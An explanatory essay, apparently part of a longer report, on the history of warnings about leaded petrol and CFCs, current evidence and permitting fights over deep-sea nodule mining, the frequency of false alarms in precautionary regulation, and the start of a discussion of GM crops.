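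Old snow recorded the change. Patterson, Masayo Murozumi and Tsaihwa Chow cut blocks of ice from tunnels in Greenland and removed the outer layers, which their tools had contaminated. They reported in 1969 that ice from about 800 BC held less than 0.001 micrograms of lead per kilogram and that snow from 1965 held more than 0.2, at least 200 times as much. The steepest rise came after 1940, when leaded petrol use was growing quickly. Antarctic snow, further from most of the world's cars, contained about a tenth as much.

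These measurements showed that Kehoe's "normal" people had all absorbed lead from human sources, so his comparisons had no unexposed group. This removed the main reason for thinking lead in petrol harmless, although it did not show that the lead had made anyone ill.

### The phase-out and the damage

The first big reduction in lead had as much to do with engineering as with health. American carmakers planned to meet new smog rules with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases using platinum that lead ruins. The Oxford Lead Symposium explains that the EPA also limited lead on health grounds, partly because it feared that someone might invent a converter that tolerated lead. Manufacturers challenged the limits in court. In 1976 an appeals court held that the agency could act on a significant risk without first proving actual harm, the reverse of Kehoe's rule. The manufacturers took the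 case as far as the Supreme Court and lost.

The review *Lead in petrol* (1990) reports that the fall in average blood lead in the United States closely followed the decline in leaded petrol use. Between 1976 and 1980, blood lead dropped by 37%, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre. In 1979, Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with the most lead in their shed milk teeth scored about four points lower on intelligence tests than those with the least. Later studies that followed children for many years found similar losses, and scientists have found no level of lead that is clearly safe for a child's brain.

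In the 1970s, Japan became the first country to remove lead from most of its petrol. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996 and the European Union in 2000, with a few temporary exceptions. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped selling it by 2006. Algeria, the last country to sell it, used up its stocks in July 2021, 99 years after Clark's warning. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

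In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 each. More than 170 million of them had blood lead above 5 micrograms per decilitre in early childhood. The researchers applied the link between lead and intelligence found in other studies to national blood surveys and, for the years before those surveys, to records of petrol use. The total is therefore approximate, and is too high if poverty explains more of the link than those studies allowed for.

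Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana estimated in 2023 that lead from all sources still caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease and strokes in 2019, with a range of 2.3 to 8.3 million. Other estimates are much lower. Most of today's exposure comes from sources such as battery recycling, cookware and paint, and from soil that decades of leaded petrol helped to contaminate.

### A gas that seemed safe

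Refrigerators of the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride. All three are poisonous, and leaks of methyl chloride killed people in their homes. In 1928 Midgley, Albert Henne and Robert McNary looked for a replacement that was neither toxic nor flammable and chose dichlorodifluoromethane, later known as CFC-12. Midgley demonstrated it to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle with it.

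CFC-12 is safe to breathe in small amounts because it hardly reacts with anything. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere removes it. Rain does not wash it out, since it barely dissolves in water. The reactive molecules that break down most other gases usually begin by pulling off a hydrogen atom, and CFC-12 has none. It also does not absorb the sunlight that reaches the ground, so that light cannot break it apart. As a result, an average molecule stays in the atmosphere for about a century.

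A toxicologist in 1930 could have tested CFC-12 on animals for years without discovering the harm it would cause. The refrigerant also saved lives.

The British scientist James Lovelock was the first to find CFCs throughout the atmosphere. He had invented a detector that could pick up a few parts per trillion, and in 1971–72 he took it on a research ship from Britain to Antarctica. He found CFC-11, a gas used in spray cans, in every air sample. In 1973 he and two colleagues wrote in *Nature* that the presence of these compounds constituted "no conceivable hazard".

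Lovelock was interested in using CFCs to trace the movement of air. He was right that the amounts present were too small to poison anyone who breathed them, but he wrongly ruled out every other kind of hazard as well, in a sentence he later regretted. His measurements also showed that roughly all the CFC-11 ever made was still in the air, which led Sherwood Rowland to wonder where it would end up.

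### How chlorine destroys ozone

Rowland gave the problem to Mario Molina, a young researcher who had just joined his laboratory at the University of California, Irvine. Molina could find nothing that would break down CFCs until they drifted into the stratosphere, the layer roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up that contains most of the ozone. There, strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom:

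CCl₂F₂ + ultraviolet light → CClF₂ + Cl

The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone, and then gives it up to a free oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, the second and third reactions amount to:

O₃ + O → 2 O₂

The chlorine atom is a catalyst because it comes out of the cycle unchanged and can start again. It may destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound such as hydrogen chloride. This is how a gas present at less than one part in a billion could threaten the ozone layer. Paul Crutzen had described a similar cycle involving nitrogen oxides in 1970.

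Molina and Rowland published their warning about CFCs in *Nature* in June 1974. They realised that ozone loss would continue long after people stopped releasing these long-lived gases.

### From spray cans to a treaty

DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they threatened health. Kehoe had made much the same promise, but this time universities and government agencies were doing their own research. Within two years the US National Academy of Sciences had largely confirmed the theory.

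Shoppers began to avoid spray cans, which accounted for about half of American CFC use. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway banned most CFC aerosols in the late 1970s. Manufacturers switched to pumps or to hydrocarbon gases, which were flammable but cheaper. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, foam and solvents, and growth in those uses brought world production of the two main CFCs back to about its 1974 level by 1987.

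Meanwhile, the academy's estimate of the eventual loss of ozone rose from about 7% in 1976 to 16% in 1979, then fell to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984, as laboratories revised their measurements of how fast the reactions ran. A government that waited for the science to settle would have had less and less reason to act after 1979.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer over their station at Halley Bay was thinning every spring. October averages had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. At the Earth's surface, 100 units would form a layer one millimetre thick (NOAA, 2026), so the ozone overhead had gone from about three millimetres to less than two. NASA's satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors.

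None of the models had predicted this. They left out reactions on the icy clouds that form in the Antarctic winter, when a ring of strong wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air over the continent. On the cloud particles, stable chlorine compounds turn into forms that sunlight can split in spring. Free oxygen atoms are scarce there, so the original cycle runs slowly, but two molecules of chlorine monoxide can react with each other:

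2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

The overall result is that two ozone molecules become three oxygen molecules, again without using up any chlorine.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. That same month, research aircraft flew into the hole and found that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide rose.

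The protocol at first required richer countries only to halve their use of five CFCs by 1998. It gave poorer countries an extra ten years, and it provided for regular scientific reviews so that governments could tighten the limits. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought this forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. Later changes covered HCFCs, the first generation of substitutes, which also destroy some ozone. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added HFCs, the second generation, which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this amendment will avoid 0.3–0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

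### Why governments acted faster on CFCs

The two histories compare as follows:

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1922 | 1974 |
| Widespread use began | 1920s | 1930s |
| First lasting national limits | 1970s | 1978 |
| End of most use or production in the US | 1996 | 1996 |
| End of nearly all use or production worldwide | 2021 | 2010 |

CFC makers had less to lose from a phase-out than makers of tetraethyl lead, the additive in leaded petrol. CFCs brought in about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company could hope to sell more expensive replacements, while the Ethyl Corporation depended on its additive. This difference matters more than the small number of CFC producers, which is a common explanation for why CFCs were easier to phase out. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply, and having so few producers made negotiation and monitoring easier,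 but even fewer companies made tetraethyl lead.

Substitutes also helped, especially in spray cans. Yet DuPont had largely stopped looking for new refrigerants around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed only when regulation became likely again. The substitutes helped bring about the treaty, but the prospect of a treaty was just as important in getting them developed. Alcohol had been available as an alternative to lead since the 1920s but made little difference, because no government required anyone to use it.

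Maps let people see the ozone hole. The hole cannot explain the aerosol bans, which came seven years earlier, and the American negotiator Richard Benedick said it did not decide the Montreal talks because its cause was still uncertain. It probably had much more influence on the later decision to end CFC production entirely. In March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Three weeks later, after an international panel linked CFCs to the hole and found that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop making them.

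The protocol also banned trade in CFCs, and in some products containing them, with countries that stayed out. A country that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers, and the pressure to join grew as more countries signed. Governments rarely had to enforce the ban, which may mean that it deterred countries from staying out or that those countries would have joined anyway.

The evidence for the fund is clearer. China and India, which expected to need hundreds of millions of refrigerators, refused to sign in 1987. At the London meeting, richer countries created the Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of switching, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

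Two other differences receive less attention. From 1977 American law let the EPA restrict substances it could reasonably expect to damage the stratosphere, whereas Cumming in 1925 could only hold a conference. American officials also calculated in the 1980s that the country would gain from cutting CFCs even if other countries did not cut theirs, because fewer Americans would get skin cancer.

The comparison suggests that independent research and a legal power to act on incomplete evidence mattered more than knowing about the danger early. The companies' interests then affected how hard they resisted. Two cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered, especially with 50 years of changes in science and environmental law between them.

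### The world without the protocol

In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues modelled what would have happened if CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065 two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared, and people in temperate countries would have burned after about five minutes in the midday summer sun. In 2021 Paul Young and colleagues added the effect of the extra ultraviolet light on plants. They found that damaged vegetation would have absorbed so much less carbon dioxide that the planet would have warmed by a further 0.5 to 1 °C by 2100, on top of the warming from the CFCs themselves.

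These are upper limits on what the treaty achieved, because governments would hardly have let production grow for another 80 years while crops failed and skin cancer became more common. A fairer comparison would be with a weaker or later agreement, but nobody knows what that would have contained. In 2015, Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues avoided much of the guesswork by studying a shorter period. They calculated that without the protocol, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40% larger by 2013.

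### The ozone layer in 2026

Under the protocol, scientists assess the ozone layer every four years. The full text of the new edition is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* by WMO, the United Nations' weather agency.

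The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of recovery. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, with a maximum ozone loss more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest by area in 48 years of monitoring, because an unusually strong polar vortex kept more air cold enough for ozone-destroying clouds. NOAA puts its average peak-season extent at 25 million square kilometres. It would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

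The treaty's exemptions now cause more concern than its original targets. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances it covers. But the treaty does not restrict the use of these substances as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that negotiators assumed only about 0.5% would escape. Emissions have been larger. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock emissions and spacecraft debris could together delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade. Governments discussed feedstocks in November 2025 but did not reach an agreement, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

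The Multilateral Fund is also shrinking. It pays for projects in poorer countries through UN agencies and the World Bank, as described in WMO's *Expanding the Watch*. The treaty's expert panel estimated that the fund would need $1.28–1.75 billion for 2027–2029, according to the trade publication Refindustry. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, down from $965 million for the previous three years. Nearly half of the $695 million was left over from earlier years.

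The protocol still depends on people measuring the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2013, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Other scientists used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell quickly after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Few stations elsewhere could have located the source so precisely. At the November 2026 meeting governments discussed building more, especially in the global South, but could not agree on the terms for the countries that would host them.

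## Deep-sea mining: a decision being made now

Leaded petrol and CFCs were in use all over the world before governments restricted them. Companies have been testing machines on the deep seabed since the 1970s, but nobody has yet mined it commercially, so governments can still decide whether to restrict the industry before it starts.

Most of the interest in deep-sea mining is in polymetallic nodules, dark, potato-sized lumps that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. The crew of HMS *Challenger*, a British research ship, discovered them in 1873. The main target is the Clarion–Clipperton Zone, six million square kilometres of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. An estimated 21 billion tonnes of nodules lie there on the mud or half-buried in it, mostly more than four kilometres below the sea surface.

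### Collectors, plumes and nodules

A collector vehicle crawls across the seabed and picks up nodules and the top few centimetres of mud with a rake or jets of water. It leaves most of the mud behind as a drifting cloud, or plume, which settles on the surrounding seabed. Pumps or compressed air lift the nodules through a pipe to a ship. The crew separate the nodules from the water and send the water back down with fine mud and crushed nodule still in it. This creates a second plume far above the seabed. In a 2022 trial, the ship released the water at a depth of about 1,200 metres.

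One mine would cover roughly 400 square kilometres a year for 20 years, according to *Long-term impact and biological recovery in a deep-sea mining track* (Jones, Arias and colleagues, 2025). The total would be about 8,000 square kilometres.

Nodules grow only millimetres in a million years, as metals from seawater and mud collect in layers around a fragment such as a shark's tooth. The average nodule at the site Jones and his colleagues surveyed was 72 millimetres across. Even if a nodule's width grew by ten millimetres every million years, it would take more than seven million years to reach that size.

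Sponges, anemones and many corals need a hard surface to attach to, and nodules are almost the only one on these plains. Amon, Ziegler and colleagues (2016), in *Insights into the abundance and diversity of abyssal megafauna*, distinguished 170 kinds of larger animal in one exploration area and found about half of them only on nodules. Most of those animals could not return to a mined area, even if the mud recovered fully. But Jones and colleagues saw a few black corals growing directly on mud, so some species may depend less on nodules.

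### A track made in 1979

In March 1979 the Ocean Minerals Company tested a collector nine metres wide from the ship *Hughes Glomar Explorer*. Over four days the machine drove about two kilometres north and back. In 2023 Jones and colleagues sent a remotely operated vehicle to the site. They compared the track with the seabed just beside it, which the collector's sediment plume had probably covered, and with untouched seabed two kilometres away. They also had photographs of the area from 1978, before the test.

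The track had hardly changed in 44 years. Mud settles there at no more than 11.5 millimetres per thousand years, so at most about half a millimetre had built up since the test. The machine's screw-shaped drives had left furrows 20 to 80 centimetres deep. Modern vehicles run on caterpillar tracks and should sink much less.

The researchers counted fewer than 0.1 animals longer than two centimetres per square metre where the rake had passed, compared with 0.33 in the untouched area and 0.28 in the 1978 photographs. They saw two large sponges on the collection track, both on nodules that the machine had apparently missed. Xenophyophores, single-celled organisms that can grow to several centimetres, had colonised even the most disturbed mud, although several kinds remained scarce.

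Small animals living in the mud were about as common near the track as in the untouched area. The team could not tell exactly where some samples had landed and counted everything within ten metres of the track as disturbed. Some of those samples may have come from mud the machine never touched, which weakens the result. In the plume area, larger animals were more common than on untouched seabed.

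### Before and after the 2022 trial

The second study examined a much larger test with a modern machine. In October 2022, Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, and the offshore contractor Allseas drove a prototype collector along 80 kilometres of seabed and brought up more than 3,000 tonnes of nodules. *Impacts of an industrial deep-sea mining trial on macrofaunal biodiversity* (Stewart, Wiklund and colleagues, 2025) reports counts of the animals in the mud before and after the test. The Metals Company paid for the research, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Deep-Sea Mining Test in the Pacific Drastically Reduced Biodiversity and Animal Populations*.

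The researchers took 80 samples on four expeditions, three before the trial and one two months after it. They sorted 4,350 animals, mostly worms, crustaceans and molluscs between 0.3 millimetres and two centimetres long, and distinguished 788 species. They also sampled control sites that the machine did not touch. The averages just before and after the trial were:

| Site | Animals per m², September 2022 | December 2022 | Species per sample, September 2022 | December 2022 |
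|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining tracks | 168 | 106 | 32.5 | 22.2 |
| Plume area, 400 m from the tracks | 168 | 178 | 32.5 | 32.6 |
| Nearer control site | 215 | 234 | 34.8 | 45.2 |
| Farther control site | 170 | 225 | 35.0 | 42.8 |

(The September figures for the tracks and the plume area are the same because both were then part of one undisturbed test area.)

Animal density in the tracks fell by 37% and the number of species per sample by 32%. The species count fell mainly because there were fewer animals to count. A random draw of 100 animals from the tracks would contain about 80 species on average, much the same as elsewhere, which suggests that the machine removed animals indiscriminately.

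By November 2020, before the machine arrived, density in the test area had already halved to 332 animals per square metre, perhaps because less food was sinking from the surface. Someone who compared only the first and last expeditions would have blamed the machine for the entire 68% fall.

The 37% figure may be too low. Animal density at the control sites rose by about a fifth on average between September and December, although that could be chance. If density in the test area would otherwise have risen as much, the machine removed nearly half of the animals.

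The plume result is only partly reassuring. Density in the plume area did not fall, but with only five highly variable samples, the researchers would probably have missed a fall of a third. The number of species per sample stayed level in the plume area but rose by about a quarter at the control sites. Stewart and colleagues also found that a few common species had become more dominant in the plume area, which lowered its overall diversity.

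### From a test to a mine

The 1979 test disturbed about 0.4 square kilometres, an area a commercial mine would cover in about nine hours. Animals could recolonise the test track from untouched mud a few metres away. In the middle of a mined area, the nearest untouched mud might be kilometres away, so recovery could be much slower. Plumes from years of continuous work could also overlap and build up, which a short trial cannot reproduce.

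Stewart's team sampled only once after the trial, so their results don't measure recovery. They also left out the animals most at risk from mining, those attached to nodules, which they are studying separately.

Neither study examined the water that the ship discharges. Michael Dowd and colleagues at the University of Hawaii reported in 2025 that particles from the 2022 discharge were much less nutritious than the natural ones that small drifting animals eat. Mining could plausibly affect food webs far above the seabed in this way, but nobody has measured the effect of a discharge that lasts for years.

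The studies also cannot show whether mining would drive species to extinction. About 45% of the species that Stewart and colleagues identified were found only once, so nobody knows whether they live only there or are widespread. The International Seabed Authority (ISA), which regulates mining in international waters, has set aside large protected areas, but one of the researchers said in a National Oceanography Centre statement (2025) that "we have no idea, for the most part, of what lives in them".

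### Metals, forests and unnamed species

Supporters of mining argue that the metals have to come from somewhere. Indonesia produces more than half of the world's nickel, and its mines clear rainforest. Most cobalt comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where some miners, including children, dig it by hand. Nobody lives on the abyssal plains, and there are few animals per square metre. A nodule contains several useful metals, and miners do not have to dig through rock to reach it. In a 2020 study funded by the firm that became The Metals Company, Daina Paulikas and colleagues calculated that making battery metals from nodules would produce about 70% less carbon dioxide than making them from ores on land. Supporters also point out that bottom trawlers already scrape millions of square kilometres of seabed each year.

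But nodules form a single thin layer, so a mine has to cover a large area. The 1979 site held 18.6 kilograms of nodules per square metre, which at a typical nickel content of 1.3% contain about a quarter of a kilogram of nickel. A layer of Indonesian ore several metres thick holds hundreds of times as much under each square metre. Whether mining nodules does less damage per tonne of metal therefore depends on how one weighs a small area of rainforest against a much larger area of sparsely inhabited mud.

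Demand for the metals is also doubtful. Lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain neither nickel nor cobalt, made up nearly half of the world's electric car battery market by 2024. Metal from the seabed might lower prices and close some mines on land, or just add to the total mined.

Opponents' strongest argument is that mining could permanently harm life that scientists know little about. Scientists have not formally described about 90% of the species collected in the zone, and the nodules would not grow back. Animals living in the mud may also recover slowly. In 1989 German scientists dragged a plough-harrow across the seabed off Peru without removing any nodules, and seven years later the diversity of worms there was still lower. *Biological responses to disturbance from simulated deep-sea polymetallic nodule mining* (2017) compared such experiments and found that the disturbance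 reduced density and diversity in most studies and most groups of animals.

The argument that deep-sea mining could spare forests and people is serious, but the case for urgency is much weaker. Manufacturers already have batteries that don't use two of the main metals, and the nodules will still be there if governments wait.

### Two routes to a permit

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national waters is the "common heritage of humankind", and only the ISA may authorise mining there. The authority has issued exploration contracts since 2001 but has not finished the rules for commercial mining. In 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru, which sponsors NORI, invoked a clause that gave the authority two years to finish the rules, but the authority missed the deadline.

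In July 2025 the authority's council finished a line-by-line reading of 107 draft regulations without agreeing on them, according to *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure* (Bottollier-Depois, 2025). It failed to agree again a year later, and *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026) lists environmental goals, the rights of coastal states and rules against monopolies among the open questions. Some delegates doubted that mining would earn enough to share, especially if countries with mines on land need compensation. By then 46 countries supported a moratorium or a precautionary pause.

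The United States has not joined the convention and relies on its own Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980. It had hardly used the act before President Trump signed an order on 24 April 2025 to speed up permits, including those for international waters. The order was meant to secure American supplies of metals and reduce dependence on rival countries. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied within days.

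The 1980 act allows a permit only if mining "cannot reasonably be expected" to have a significant adverse effect on the environment. This puts some of the burden of proof on the company but offers little protection against effects nobody has thought of.

The company is pursuing both routes at once. NORI signed a 15-year exploration contract with the International Seabed Authority in July 2011, and the authority's council extended it by five years on 20 July 2026 (International Seabed Authority, 2026). Several governments insisted that the extension did not settle whether NORI had met its obligations. Greenpeace told the council that data NORI collected under the contract had informed the American application. In January the authority had asked its contractors about possible breaches, and NORI and a sister company asked an international tribunal to suspend the inquiry. On 18 July the tribunal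 told the authority to explain its procedure to the two companies and told both sides not to aggravate the dispute. It has not yet decided the case.

The US ocean agency, NOAA, published The Metals Company's application in August 2026. The next month, conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying the exploration part without releasing studies of its environmental effects, according to *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), a statement by the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the plaintiffs. Certification moves an application forward but does not grant a licence. On 9 November the company said it expected a decision on both the exploration licence and the mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). The decision was still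 pending in early December. On 4 December another firm, Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026), announced that NOAA had found its exploration application fully compliant with the act.

The US government has moved faster in its own waters, where it does not need the ISA's consent. In November 2026 it awarded its first deep-sea mining leases, for exploration off American Samoa. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports a bid of $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. The auction went ahead days after a federal judge found that regulators had broken wildlife protection law, according to Euronews' *US auctions first ever deep-sea mining leases, ignoring court ruling* (2026).

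### Which of the four questions have answers

Some effects of deep-sea mining are already known before its adoption. A collector removes the nodules and many of the animals in its path, and larger animals remain scarce there for decades. It is uncertain how far the plumes will spread and how many species are at risk. There may also be effects that nobody has thought of. In 2024 Andrew Sweetman and colleagues reported that nodules might produce oxygen in the dark, which hardly anyone had suspected. Other scientists, including some at The Metals Company, dispute the measurements.

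Marine biologists have warned about deep-sea mining for decades, and they have seabed experiments to support their warnings. Their evidence for lasting local damage is strong. The warning that mining would cause extinctions is plausible, but it rests mainly on how little anyone knows about where the species live.

Forty-six governments want to delay mining, others want the rules finished so that it can begin, and the United States is processing applications without the ISA.

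Commercial deep-sea mining has not begun, so nobody can yet say how long effective action will take. Governments have an unusual opportunity to act before companies build fleets and processing plants that depend on mining. If governments allow mining, a later ban would prevent further losses but would not bring back the nodules already removed.

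## Warnings that proved wrong and the cost of heeding them

People study leaded petrol, CFCs and the Newfoundland cod fishery because harm followed. Historians seldom write about warnings that came to nothing, so these cases cannot show how often warnings are right. They are therefore not enough to establish that governments should heed the warnings about deep-sea mining.

The European Environment Agency describes *Late lessons*, the best-known collection of cases, as an illustration of how damaging it can be to neglect the precautionary principle. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the editors of the 2001 volume asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary but received no suitable ones, so every case in the volume was a missed harm.

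### How often a warning is right

Suppose companies introduce 1,000 technologies and 50 of them do serious harm. People warn about 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone warned | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Nobody warned | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

People had warned about 40 of the 50 disasters, or 80%, so a historian who studies them may decide that warnings deserve great respect. But a regulator has to act in advance, when there are 230 warnings and only 40 of them, or about 17%, are right.

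If she restricts all 230 technologies, she pays for 230 restrictions and prevents 40 harms. Assuming that each restriction costs the same and works completely, the policy pays only if:

harm avoided in each harmful case > (230 ÷ 40) × cost of a restriction = 5.75 × cost of a restriction

Harm on the scale of leaded petrol's could easily exceed this threshold, but minor harm would not. The warnings are still informative, because technologies that drew warnings are 13 times as likely to be harmful as those that did not. If people warned about only 5% of harmless technologies, nearly half of warnings would be right and the threshold would fall to about 2.2.

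Nobody knows what share of warnings are valid. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes one of the few attempts to find out, by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University. He took 31 public controversies about technology from 1948 to 1971, listed by an earlier researcher, and judged them with decades of hindsight. He found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. At that rate the threshold would be only 1.7, but warnings that become public controversies may be better founded than most.

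Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was true. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity a warning received made no difference to how likely it was to be right. The source of a warning is a rough guide at best, because Rachel Carson was not working at a research institution when she wrote *Silent Spring*, and the alarming experiments on carbon dioxide and fish behaviour came from established scientists but did not hold up.

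A better estimate would need a list of suspected risks chosen without regard to how they turned out. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) showed how to make one in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*. They combined hundreds of published lists into a single list of 2,878 separate risks and drew 100 at random, but they used the sample to compare how strictly Europe and the United States regulate, not to find out which risks were real.

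### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases that somebody had already called over-regulation. They found 88, which they first reported in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007).

They accepted a case as a false alarm only if it met two conditions. Regulators had to have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence had to give at least "high confidence", defined as 67–95%, that the activity did not pose that risk. They relied on international scientific panels where they could, then on national bodies, then on journal articles. Their list divides as follows:

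| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Claim that considers only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk increases another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Two of the four false alarms led to restrictions on a technology. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism causing these cancers appears not to operate in people. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission to sterilise canned bacon with radiation, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. They approved no more uses of food irradiation until the 1980s, although later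 reviews concluded that irradiated food was safe to eat.

The other two warnings were about diseases. In 1971 the US Agriculture Department had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a fungus to destroy much of the crop, but the fungus did much less damage than the year before. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because the vaccine seemed to cause a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome. The epidemic never came, and the programme cost the federal government more than $100 million, plus another $83 million in compensation.

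Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed harms. Their study cannot establish this, because it confirmed four of 88 alleged false alarms, whereas the error rate of precautionary regulation is the share of all precautionary restrictions that proved unnecessary. Most of the 88 come from a few books by critics, who had also called global warming and ozone depletion false alarms. Adding more bad examples of that kind would lower the share of confirmed false alarms without changing how often regulators err.

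The 32 unresolved cases may also include false alarms, which can stay unresolved for decades because it is much harder to show that something is harmless than that it is harmful. If all 32 turned out to be harmless and regulators had acted on each, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 36.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects to the "real risk" category. He argues that the researchers counted some highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as facts, or statistical associations as proof of cause. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. At least one of their questionable choices does not favour precaution, because they listed BSE as unresolved although people had died of the human form of the disease.

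The definition also leaves out harm from alarms that regulators did not act on. The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of the agency's approach, complained about this on the Cambridge Network's website. The MMR vaccine is the clearest example. Health agencies kept recommending it, but frightened parents refused it and British vaccination rates fell. A study of regulation can reasonably exclude such cases, but an account of the harm done by false warnings should include them.

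Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms do less lasting damage because regulators can correct them quickly, and that false alarms can even lead to useful inventions. Yet the warning label on saccharin lasted until 2000. Nobody can count the inventions that a restriction prevented, although those that followed it are easy to count. According to Mazur, regulators who raise a false alarm also lose credibility and find it harder to deal with the next risk.

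The philosopher Daniel Steel made a similar historical argument in a 2015 book. He held that policy should lean towards precaution because long, costly delays have been common in environmental policy and seriously harmful overreactions rare. Boyer (2019), in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*, finds the book convincing overall but notes that this history concerns catastrophic threats to health and the environment, while Steel applies the precautionary principle much more widely, even to preventive war.

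### Genetically modified crops

Farmers began to grow genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in 1996. Most of these crops make Bt, a bacterial protein that kills certain insects, or survive spraying with a weedkiller. Critics feared that the new genes would make food poisonous or allergenic, harm wildlife and spread to wild plants.

Evidence supported some of these fears. In 1996 scientists found that a soybean with a gene from the Brazil nut could cause reactions in people allergic to the nuts, and its developer abandoned it before it went on sale. In 1999 John Losey and colleagues fed monarch butterfly caterpillars milkweed leaves dusted with pollen from Bt maize. Nearly half died within four days, while all those given leaves with ordinary maize pollen survived.

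Losey's team had not measured how much pollen caterpillars encounter in the wild. Other researchers measured this over the next two years and found that the usual amounts did little harm. One variety's pollen was much more toxic, and the maker stopped selling that variety.

The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. In 2015 more than half of its member states used a new right to ban their cultivation. European farmers now grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, and most of it is grown in Spain.

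In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies, after reviewing about 900 studies, found no substantiated evidence that food from existing GM crops was less safe than other food. It examined animal feeding experiments and the crops' chemical composition, and compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they had eaten very little. It found no differences in cancer, obesity, diabetes, kidney disease or food allergies that it could link to GM food. This comparison should reveal a large effect but would miss a small one, because so many other things affect national disease rates.

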